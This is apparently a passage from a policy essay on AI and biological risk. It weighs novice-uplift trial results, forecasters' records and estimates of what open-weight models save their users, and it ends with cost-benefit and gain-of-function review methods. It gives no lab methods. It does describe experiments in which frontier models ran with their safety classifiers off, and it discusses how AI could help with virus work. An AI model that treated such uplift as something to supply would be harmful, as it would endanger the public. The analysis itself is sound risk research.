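Researchers can investigate directly whether AI passes Righetti's first test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus. Righetti is one of the senior authors. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to use either the internet with AI tools blocked, or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received instruction in the methods.

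The main outcome was whether a person completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This null result is weak evidence that AI had no effect, because the trial had only nine successes. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

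Other results suggest some benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because they chose it after the experiment, but the most likely interpretation is still that AI helps modestly.

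Righetti's scenario has an elevenfold increase, from 1% to 11%. Multiplying 1% by 1.42 gives 1.4%, and the top of the range gives only 2.6%. The tasks differ, but the models of mid-2025 probably fell well short of his threshold. This doesn't refute his model or the survey's 1.25%, because both estimate what would follow if AI crossed a threshold.

The trial casts more doubt on the survey's 1.5% estimate, which was conditional on AI reaching a virology test score that OpenAI's o3 had already reached by April 2025. Participants in the trial could use o3, yet they completed the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine. The model's high test score did not translate into a large advantage for beginners in the lab.

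Results on computer-based tasks are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it and sometimes outscored experts. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Models often gave participants incorrect technical information. Much of the work is also physical, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

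A small effect can matter if it applies to enough people. Righetti's model includes 20 million science graduates, so raising their success rate by one percentage point would add 200,000 people with the necessary skill. A trial with 153 participants is too small to detect a change of that size. It can provide evidence against a large effect on beginners, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect that matters.

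The researchers made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But they also allowed only 39 four-hour sessions and banned study at home, which made it harder, since a determined person could carry on for years. The participants were novices, so the trial did not test people who already have some training, who may be better at getting useful answers out of a model and spotting the bad ones.

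The result also comes from models that are now more than a year old, and participants had GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues expect both the models and people's skill in using them to improve, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. It stays relevant a little longer for open-weight models, because their capabilities lag behind those of closed models. The models in the study also ran without classifiers, as a misuser's copy of an open model would. But the study compared people using AI with people not using it, so measuring the effect of openness would take a third group using the same models with their safeguards on.

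### The forecasters' record

Nobody has seen the event that the survey and the model describe, so the accuracy of their numbers depends on the judgement behind them. There are now a few ways to check that judgement on related questions.

Forecasters badly misjudged how soon AI would do well on virology tests. Most of those in the 2025 survey did not expect it to match the top virology team until after 2030. SecureBio, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, found that o3 had done so within months of their answers, which put those forecasts off by five years or more. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only part of the same test. The estimates of the consequences that the press reported came from the same forecasters.

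Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on the laboratory trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before it was known.

| Median forecast | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
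| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups could be partly chance. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve and overestimated how much a given level of ability would help people. These errors make total risk harder to estimate, since they may partly cancel out but can't be assumed to.

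The same study casts doubt on the fivefold increase. TIME's headline in July 2025 was that "today's AI" could make pandemics five times more likely, on the reasoning that experts had estimated the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, and AI had passed it. Parry and colleagues ran their survey later in 2025, when that result was public. If people in this field held the conditional view, the median should have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. The comparison is imperfect because the panel was different and some companies had strengthened their safeguards by then. Still, it suggests that experts don't reliably predict how a future development would change their estimates.

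After learning the result of the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median forecast was 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold gain in success rate to roughly double the risk of an outbreak.

The median also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first round, the middle half of the 77 forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the second round, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers by then, so some of the added agreement may be imitation.

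Experts and superforecasters had disagreed before, in a 2022 tournament. The median expert put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2030 at 1.22%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.25%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)*. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams found the smallest gap on catastrophes from natural pathogens, with estimates of 0.85% and 1%. Everyone can consult the long history of natural epidemics, but where there is no such history, people rely on assumptions, which differ.

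Experience will not settle the matter soon either. If the true annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is 86%. A decade without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, and even a century without one would happen about one time in five at the higher risk. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* notes that weather forecasters are well calibrated and that the kind and frequency of feedback affect overconfidence. Forecasters of biological attack get almost no feedback. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reports that both experts and laypeople typically underestimated the toll of COVID-19 in Britain even with the epidemic already under way, though experts came closer.

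Better procedures can remove some errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has experts estimate each step of a scenario individually before discussing it, and questions them in a way designed to reduce overconfidence. This keeps one confident person from determining everyone's estimate, but it can't supply missing data about how many people would attempt an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)*, a critical review, had already found that the underlying studies were at an early stage and often speculative. Even a trial as large as Hong and colleagues' improves on that evidence for only one of Righetti's six parameters.

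For now, the figures are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. In the model, better laboratory advice might add only a few thousand expected deaths if willingness to attack stays extremely low, but the total climbs quickly if willingness is higher. Officials cannot treat 0.15% or 1.0% as a measured rate, as an insurer can with the rate of house fires.

Forecasts of intermediate steps are easier to test than forecasts of attacks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack will happen, so checking them requires an attack, whereas a laboratory trial takes weeks. Parry and colleagues' respondents expect 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat with current models found 25%, it would show that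 the forecasters had again underestimated the pace of progress, and by their own account they should then more than double their estimate of the risk.

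## Estimates of what open models are worth

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated that buyers of AI could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones. It estimated that open models were already saving their users much less, between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year.

Frank Nagle, a researcher at MIT, is also the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects and promotes their use. In his summary for the foundation, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), he calls open models "economically indispensable". The working paper is more cautious, and most of the objections below start from its own caveats.

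### From one marketplace to $24.8 billion

The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers a single connection to hundreds of AI models, open and closed. Nagle and Yue recorded the price and daily usage of each model from May to September 2025. They measured usage in tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They measured performance with public benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

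| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | About 80% | About 20% |
| Share of revenue | About 96% | About 4% |
| Average price per million tokens | $1.86 | $0.23 |
| GPQA score relative to closed models | 100% | 90% |

Open models are cheap largely because any company with the hardware can sell access to them. Sixteen providers offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Yet open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores.

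To estimate the possible saving, Nagle and Yue looked at every closed model in every week from June to August. If an open model scored higher on a benchmark and cost less, they moved all of the closed model's usage to it and calculated

saving = tokens used × (closed price − open price)

For example, Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. Nagle and Yue made the same comparison across four benchmarks, using three rules for choosing among the open models that qualified. On average, 92% of the closed models had a better and cheaper open alternative. Switching to the open models lowered average prices by 70.7% and raised benchmark scores by 14.3%.

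They then multiplied the median reduction in spending, 70.6%, by an estimate of the whole market for 2025, $35.1 billion, to get $24.8 billion.

### How big was the market?

OpenRouter handled about 1% of that market at most, so the headline depends heavily on the $35.1 billion. Nagle and Yue derived it from a survey by a venture-capital firm, Menlo Ventures (2025), which put spending on access to models at $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion by the middle of 2025. They treated the $8.4 billion as six months' spending and fitted an exponential curve,

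f(t) = 0.896 e^(2.304t)

where f is spending in billions of dollars a year and t the number of years since the start of 2024. On this curve spending grows tenfold every year, and the second half of 2025 alone comes to $26.7 billion. Their appendix shows that a straight line or a power law would fit the same two figures and give a much smaller total.

Later evidence also supports a smaller total. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, published in December 2025 by partners at Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put the whole year's spending at $12.5 billion. The research firm Gartner (2025) had forecast $14.2 billion worldwide.

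| Basis for the 2025 market | Market | Saving at 70.6% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, scaled up | $60.4bn | $42.6bn |
| Google's token count, scaled up | $42.7bn | $30.2bn |
| Menlo Ventures, exponential curve | $35.1bn | $24.8bn |
| Menlo Ventures, power law | $24.9bn | $17.6bn |
| Menlo Ventures, straight line | $21.2bn | $15.0bn |
| Gartner's forecast | $14.2bn | $10.0bn |
| Tully and colleagues | $12.5bn | $8.8bn |

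Nagle and Yue calculated the top three savings; the others apply their rate to the remaining market sizes.

Menlo's two figures are hard to reconcile. If companies had spent $8.4 billion by June, they spent only $4.1 billion in the rest of the year, even though it was a year of rapid growth. The $8.4 billion may have been an annual rate, although the firm's press release, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), describes it as six months' spending. Or Menlo may have changed what it counted. The December figure rests on a survey of American companies and leaves out cloud services that run models, so it could understate worldwide spending. Even so, a saving of around $10 billion looks easier to defend than $24.8 billion.

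For the two highest estimates, Nagle and Yue scaled up from OpenRouter's share of OpenAI's business. But OpenAI's customers mostly seem to buy from it directly, which makes OpenRouter's share unusually small and the inferred market too large.

### Why buyers stayed with closed models

An informed buyer who pays ten times as much for a model with a lower benchmark score presumably gets something else for the money. Nagle and Yue list possible reasons for the choice, such as reliability, legal recourse against an established supplier, and software that a team has already tuned to one model. They also list mistakes, such as not knowing that a better open model exists or believing that using one makes private data public.

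They can't tell how much each reason matters, and what the $24.8 billion means depends on the answer. If buyers are mistaken, the money is a real loss that better information could prevent. If they are making an informed choice, it roughly measures what they will pay for qualities of closed models that benchmarks miss, which is nearly the opposite of a benefit of openness.

There is some evidence for the second reading. Menlo Ventures found that buyers consistently chose performance over price, and that only 11% had changed supplier in the past year. The benchmarks may also miss the performance those buyers wanted. One of the four, LiveCodeBench, consists of programming-contest problems, whereas many customers pay for help with large existing programs. Nor does the estimate subtract the cost of switching, as Nagle acknowledges in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they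 more widely used?*

Nagle and Yue point out that buyers could have got part of the saving without open models, by moving to newer, cheaper closed ones. Society as a whole also gains less than customers do, because customers' lower bills reduce sellers' revenue.

The smaller figure is more useful for a net-effect calculation. Nagle and Yue estimated what users of open models would have paid if those models had not existed and they had moved to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. Spending would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5%. With their market size of $35.1 billion, that increase is the smaller figure, $350 million to $1.23 billion. With a market size of $12.5 billion, it would be about $125 million to $440 million.

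This estimate measures a benefit people actually received against a stated alternative, but it is incomplete. It holds the prices of closed models fixed, although competition from open models probably keeps them down. It also omits models that people run on their own machines or fine-tune, and what other developers learn from published weights. Nagle and Yue think these wider effects could be larger than anything they measured.

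### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers were clearly not representative of the market. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic earned about 62% of the revenue that went to the ten largest model makers on OpenRouter, and OpenAI earned about 8%. Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic received 40% of corporate spending that year and OpenAI received 27%.

Nagle and Yue argue that the bias makes their result conservative. People who choose a marketplace built for switching should be more open to alternatives than most, so if even they underuse open models, everyone else probably underuses them more. This is reasonable for companies that buy access online. It does not apply to a hospital that runs a model on its own servers, which never appears in the data and may value openness more than any OpenRouter customer.

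Closed models almost certainly no longer have an 80% share on OpenRouter. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, a French analysis from September 2026, found that the platform's monthly usage had grown nearly 18-fold in eleven months and that Chinese models accounted for almost two-thirds of it in July. In the week ending 22 November, they processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. These figures count Chinese models rather than open ones, but many leading Chinese models have public weights. Some buyers are now making the saving that Nagle and Yue described. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive said saves millions.

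By contrast, Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures found that the open-model share of use by large companies fell from 19% to 11% during 2025, with Chinese open models at just 1%. Menlo Ventures has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has a financial interest on both sides of this comparison.

### A report for Meta and a model of developers' motives

The Linux Foundation published a more enthusiastic account, *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, in May 2025. Meta, the maker of Llama, commissioned it. Meta's announcement, *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025), highlights that 89% of organisations using AI use some open-source AI, and that two-thirds of those surveyed think it is cheaper to deploy than the alternatives.

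The 89% is consistent with the 11% that Tully and colleagues found, because a bank that uses one small open model to sort its email counts towards the 89% just as much as a company that runs everything on Llama. Belief that open models are cheaper is weaker evidence than a comparison of bills. The foundation's report reviews existing evidence, and Nagle (2025), in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, lists a detailed comparison of the costs of open and closed AI among the questions it leaves for future research. A follow-up on India, which the Linux Foundation (2026) also produced with Meta, reports that 76% of Indian start-ups use open-source AI. Like the 89%, this figure counts users and does not estimate what they would have done otherwise.

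Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, asked why companies give models away at all. They studied 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, and scored each for openness on six features, including its licence and how much its maker disclosed about the training data. In their model, a company increases openness until the cost of a little more equals the gain:

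marginal cost = φ × short-run effect + ν × long-run effect

The short-run effect is the extra developers who adopt the model now, and φ is what those developers are worth to the company. The long-run effect is the improvement in the next model from what the company learns from those developers, and ν reflects how much the company values that improvement. Jamison and Yu found that short-run benefits cover less than half of the immediate cost. They conclude that companies open their models mainly as an investment in later ones.

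The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody can observe the cost of openness, so Jamison and Yu inferred it from the companies' choices, using an assumed value of 2.5 for φ. They then used that cost to estimate φ and got 0.03. They tried repeating the procedure until the assumed and estimated values agreed, but the calculation was unstable.

Every model in the study's sample also had downloadable weights, so the study compares more and less generous forms of open release and can't show what a company gains or loses by publishing weights at all. Even a perfect version would estimate only the value to the company. It would count a student's learning from a free model, or a victim's losses to fraud, only to the extent that they affected the company.

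### Downloads and scientific papers

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of them. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated software test may download the same small model every night. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find that other measures of usage show similar trends.

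Scientific papers give a better idea of what people do with the models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and identified 157,446 that used a language model in the research. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Among those that used several families, 87.2% used at least one open-weight family.

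Dunivin warns against reading this as scientists choosing openness so that others can repeat their work. Much of the recent growth came from Qwen and other Chinese models, and researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model. Price, language and availability could explain much of the pattern. The study also doesn't estimate how many of these papers would have gone ahead with a closed model.

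### Benefits without a price

Safety research is the easiest of the remaining benefits to count. Someone could pick out those of Dunivin's papers that study AI safety and needed the weights, for instance to trace how a model represents a false statement. Suppose that 1,000 safety papers used a new open model. If 700 could have used a hosted service and another 250 an older open model, the release made 50 possible. That count is a poor measure of their worth, because the 50 might contain one finding that prevents a serious accident, or none that anyone uses, and some might also teach people how to remove safeguards.

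*Privacy* is harder to measure because private use leaves few traces. A survey could ask hospitals and law firms how many records they process with models on their own machines. Using an open model through OpenRouter would not qualify, because the data still go to an outside company. The extra money that organisations spend on running their own models would give a rough price for privacy. But the patient whose records might leak does not choose the system, and the hospital may spend too little on protecting those records. Organisations may also spend some of the money for other reasons, such as speed or control.

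For minority languages, one could count the adapted models on Hugging Face for each language, test how well they work and estimate how many people use them. *The Value of Open Source AI for the Canadian Economy* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) suggests fine-tuning models to reflect Canada's communities and identities. Market prices would be a bad guide to the value of such models. A model for a language with 5,000 speakers will never generate much revenue, and a poor community can't pay much even for something it needs badly. A model that helps to keep a language in use also benefits children who are not yet born. However, a closed model may already handle the language well, in which case counting users would overstate what the open one adds.

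Independence from a few suppliers works like insurance. Three companies received 88% of corporate spending on language models in 2025, by Tully and colleagues' estimate. A customer with its own copy of an open model can keep working if a supplier raises prices or shuts off a service, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026. In principle, the copy is worth the expected loss it prevents, minus the cost of keeping it. If a disruption would cost a firm $10 million and has a 2% chance of happening each year, protection is worth up to $200,000 a year, but nobody has a good estimate of the actual chance. Open models can also create a new dependence. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new adapted models in February 2026 started from Alibaba's Qwen models. The developers who adapted them can keep the current version but rely on Alibaba for the next one.

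*Dispersed power* is the hardest to value, although economists have a standard measure of concentration. They square each company's market share and add the results, so a monopoly scores 1 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to 0. The three largest suppliers' shares of 40%, 27% and 21% give about 0.28. If each lost a quarter of its share to many small rivals, the score would fall to about 0.16. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's download history since 2020 to track which countries and developers lead among open models, so researchers could follow changes in concentration there too.

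There is no established way to convert a 0.12-point reduction in concentration into dollars or lives. People who fear a few companies or governments controlling AI would value the reduction highly, while others would give it no value or would prefer fewer, more closely regulated developers. The same spread of capability can also count as both a benefit and a harm, since it disperses power when a newspaper gains the capability and is proliferation when a criminal group does.

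## Setting the harm and benefit estimates side by side

Once a harm and a benefit are both in dollars, it is tempting to subtract one from the other. Righetti's model of biological attack puts the deaths that AI might add at about $100 billion a year. Nagle and Yue estimated that buyers of AI could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models. They did not make the comparison and neither did he, so the following is only an illustration:

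$24.8 billion − $100 billion = −$75.2 billion

Whether the harm exceeds the saving depends on the dollar value of a death and on how much of the harm comes from openness. Reasonable choices about either can reverse the apparent result, which is that the harm is four times the saving and developers should stop publishing weights.

### The value of a death and the share due to openness

Righetti's total works out to roughly $8 million per death, or $8.75 million before rounding. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, not what anyone would accept in exchange for dying. If a million people would each pay $8.75 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, they would together pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death.

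The value per death is an American figure, but an epidemic would kill people everywhere. People in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, so measuring willingness to pay country by country gives their deaths a lower value. Using one value for everyone is an ethical choice, though it seems fairer. At $2 million per death, the 12,000 deaths would come to $24 billion, slightly less than the saving, so the net loss would become a small gain without any new evidence about AI or biology.

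The $100 billion also covers AI in general. Only part of it would disappear if developers kept their weights private, and the saving equals the harm from openness when

share due to openness = saving ÷ total added loss

At Righetti's median, the break-even share is 24.8 ÷ 100, or about 25%, so the harm exceeds the saving if openness causes more than a quarter of the added deaths. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates and for $1.23 billion, Nagle and Yue's highest figure for what open models were already saving their users.

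| Estimate of deaths added per year | Loss | Break-even share, $24.8bn saving | Break-even share, $1.23bn saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (low end of Righetti's 90% range) | $10.5bn | 236% | 12% |
| 2,000 (median of his six expert reviewers) | $17.5bn | 142% | 7% |
| 6,000 (median of all 11 reviewers) | $50bn | 50% | 2.5% |
| 12,000 (Righetti's median) | $100bn | 25% | 1.2% |
| 305,000 (high end of his range) | $2.7tn | 1% | 0.05% |

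A share above 100% means the saving would exceed the loss even if openness caused the entire loss. The ends of the range are only rough bounds because they describe total deaths in the AI scenario, not the increase in deaths.

Nobody has measured the actual share. It could be large if criminals have no substitute for the model, and close to zero if they already have an equally capable open one. The break-even points range from 1% to over 100%, so these estimates cannot show even whether the net effect is positive or negative.

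### Why the subtraction fails

Better estimates would not make the saving and the loss comparable, because the two have different counterfactuals. Nagle and Yue compare what buyers paid with what they would have paid for open models that already existed. Withholding a new model would leave those older models available, so it would not forfeit the $24.8 billion. Righetti compares a world in which AI gives dangerous help with one in which it does not. The benefit of AI in general would be a closer counterpart to his figure. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) that chatbots such as ChatGPT give consumers $97 billion of value beyond what they pay. That is almost the same as Righetti's loss, but subtracting one from the other would not measure the net effect of open weights.

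Both figures are also conditional. Buyers get the saving only if they switch, which most had declined to do, and the deaths follow only if AI passes two demanding tests and nobody adds safeguards. If, purely for illustration, a tenth of the possible saving materialises and AI has a 20% chance of passing the tests, the saving falls to $2.5 billion, the expected loss falls to $20 billion, and the break-even share drops from 25% to about 12%.

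Each figure covers only a small part of the harms or benefits. Righetti suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI at that level, because it covers only individuals and very small groups. In a more severe scenario, where AI also helps to identify a virus with pandemic potential, his median rises by 50,000 deaths a year, or about $440 billion. State weapons programmes, cyberattacks and fraud would add to the harm. The saving also leaves out wider benefits of open models, and there is no reason to expect the omissions to cancel out.

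The two estimates also cover different periods. The saving is for 2025 and depends on that year's prices, whereas the loss recurs for as long as the capability is available and defences stay the same. If a model saved its users money for two years before it became obsolete, but its weights remained dangerous for ten, the saving would total about $50 billion and the loss about $1 trillion, so the break-even share would be 5%. Better vaccines or stricter checks on DNA orders could shorten the dangerous period, which would bring the share back up.

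Finally, the people who gain are often not the people who lose. Many of Nagle and Yue's "consumers" are companies, and much of what they would save is revenue that closed developers would lose. Most victims of an epidemic would have had no part in those sales. If the savings and the added deaths were spread evenly over eight billion people, each person would save about $3 and face an added yearly risk of death of 1.5 in a million, worth $13 at Righetti's value. In reality, neither would be spread evenly. Cost-benefit analysis usually approves a policy if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. That test is harder to defend when losers die than when they only pay slightly higher prices.

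### Rare, very large losses

Righetti's $100 billion estimate is based on medians. The mean is roughly four times as high because of a few enormous epidemics, and using it would cut the break-even share from 25% to about 6%.

*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) describes this problem in climate policy as a race between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damage rises as outcomes get worse. In the invented example below, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths has a 1% chance each year, and each larger epidemic is ten times as deadly as the one before. The columns show the expected deaths per year if each larger epidemic is 20, 10 or 5 times less likely than the one before.

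| Size of epidemic | 20 times less likely | 10 times less likely | 5 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 million | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 million | 125 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| **Total** | **1,875** | **4,000** | **15,000** |

In the last column, more than half of the expected deaths come from an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 12,500, so an analyst who left it out as too unlikely would miss most of the risk.

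A distribution has a fat tail if probability falls slowly as outcomes get more extreme, and a thin tail if it falls exponentially or faster. Data on ordinary events may not show which kind of tail a risk has. Weitzman compared two probability curves for the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For at least 10°C, the fat-tailed curve gave 1.4% and the thin-tailed one 0.00007%, a 20,000-fold difference.

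Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) presents a model in which people can never learn enough from experience about the worst outcomes to keep the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption finite. Taken literally, the model implies that they should give up almost anything now for protection later. Weitzman avoided the infinity by assigning a value to the survival of civilisation, analogous to the value of a statistical life, but found that the policy advice then depended heavily on the value chosen. He also quoted the jurist Richard Posner, who named bioterrorism as a catastrophe whose probability is often unknown.

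Other economists mainly reply that the infinite result is less general than it looks. It requires both a fat tail and unlimited losses, and cost-benefit analysis can still work if either is missing. Weitzman later called his choice of mathematics somewhat arbitrary and said he cared more about the underlying idea.

The reply is correct. An epidemic cannot kill more than about eight billion people, which at $8.75 million each is a loss of $70 quadrillion, so the expected loss is finite. But this is of limited help, because even a one-in-a-million yearly chance of that outcome would mean an expected loss of $70 billion a year, almost three times the possible saving from open models, and nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred million. The $8.75 million value of a statistical life is also estimated from small risks to individuals, and there is little reason to trust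 it when everyone might die.

### Same estimates, different decisions

Suppose two officials agree that a release will save $25 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $20 billion. One official subtracts this from the savings, finds a net gain of $5 billion and approves the release. The other is willing to pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, much as a householder pays more for fire insurance than the average payout. If she counts the catastrophe at one and a half times its dollar value, her weighted expected loss is $30 billion, which exceeds the savings, so she rejects the release.

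More research would not settle the disagreement between the first two officials, because they already agree about the facts. A third official might accept the same numbers but object that nobody should expose strangers to a risk of death to cut software bills. A larger saving would not answer that objection, because it concerns consent.

### The gain-of-function assessment

The US government had already tried to weigh the risk of a pandemic against the benefits of knowledge. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits, and some of it makes viruses more transmissible or more harmful to study them. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It then commissioned a risk and benefit assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. Rocco Casagrande, who led the assessment, was later one of the experts who reviewed Righetti's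 model.

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) describes a study in which Gryphon estimated how much riskier it was to work with a modified virus than with the natural one, and compared the benefits of that work with those of alternative research. For accidents, Gryphon multiplied the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that an outbreak escapes local control, and the consequences if it does. In one example Casagrande gave a month later, a type of modified seasonal influenza was two to three times as likely to escape control and might cause ten times as many deaths worldwide, so the risk was 20 to 30 times as high.

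Gryphon estimated that the risk from one virus was 20 to 30 times higher than from the other, but it could not estimate the absolute risk from either. Most laboratory accidents begin with human error, and there was so little data on errors in biology laboratories that Gryphon had to borrow rates from other industries. Comparing the two viruses cancelled out much of this uncertainty, because the same error rates applied to both. Righetti notes that other experts had used similar models of laboratory accidents and reached vastly different conclusions.

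The results also depended on the comparator. Gryphon at first used the 1918 pandemic virus, which is so dangerous that modifying a pandemic strain hardly seemed to add any risk. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft by a working group of the government's biosecurity advisory board, warned that a high-risk comparator can hide significant dangers and a low-risk one can exaggerate them. The same problem of choosing a baseline later arose with open models.

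For deliberate attacks, Gryphon could model how an outbreak would spread after someone had infected one or ten people, but not how likely anyone was to do so. Its benefit assessment had no numbers. It identified which experiments offered something that safer methods could not, such as faster-growing strains for influenza vaccines, but did not estimate how likely each benefit was or how much it would matter. The working group praised the assessment but concluded that "no direct comparison of risk to benefit" was possible for a proposed project, and that weighing the two would require value judgements.

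Officials therefore decided on a procedure instead of a number. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), the working group considered listing experiments that should be off limits but preferred eight principles for judging each proposal. These include high scientific merit, the lack of an equally effective and safer method, and a laboratory able to respond to accidents. Another is that the potential benefits justify the potential risks, so reviewers must make the comparison that Gryphon could not make.

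NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended a pause of more than three years. Proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced pandemic pathogens would go to a multidisciplinary panel before any funding decision. The dispute continued, and Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* quoted a scientist who was still "not persuaded" that the potential benefit exceeded the potential harm.

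### Partial remedies

Break-even analysis requires judging only whether a quantity is above or below a certain level, which is often easier than estimating its size. Casagrande used it because he had no estimate of the probability of a deliberate attack. He calculated that malicious acts would pose as much risk as accidents if someone covertly infected a member of the public only once every 50 to 200 years. Judging by past thefts and similar incidents, he concluded that laboratory security deserved as much attention as safety. The method works when the evidence clearly places the quantity above or below the break-even level. For open models, the plausible shares fall on both sides of 25%, so someone still has to judge which side is more likely.

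Analysts can also report a range of results instead of a single figure, as Righetti and Commey did. This prevents false precision and shows which assumptions matter most. Analysts still have to choose how wide to make the ranges, and when the result runs from a large gain to a large loss, the decision depends on how much weight the worst cases deserve.

Multi-criteria scoring avoids converting everything into dollars. Analysts score each option on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is better.

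| Criterion | Open weights | Hosted access | Weight, person A | Weight, person B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 8 | 5 | 30% | 20% |
| Research and privacy | 9 | 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Protection from severe misuse | 3 | 7 | 40% | 60% |

Under Person A's weighting, open weights score 6.3 and hosted access scores 5.5. Under Person B's, they score 5.2 and 6.0. The table shows the disagreement but cannot settle it, because the weightings are value judgements and the scores may be little more than guesses. NSABB's eight principles are a related method without weighting. A proposal has to satisfy all eight, so outstanding scientific merit cannot make up for an unsafe laboratory.

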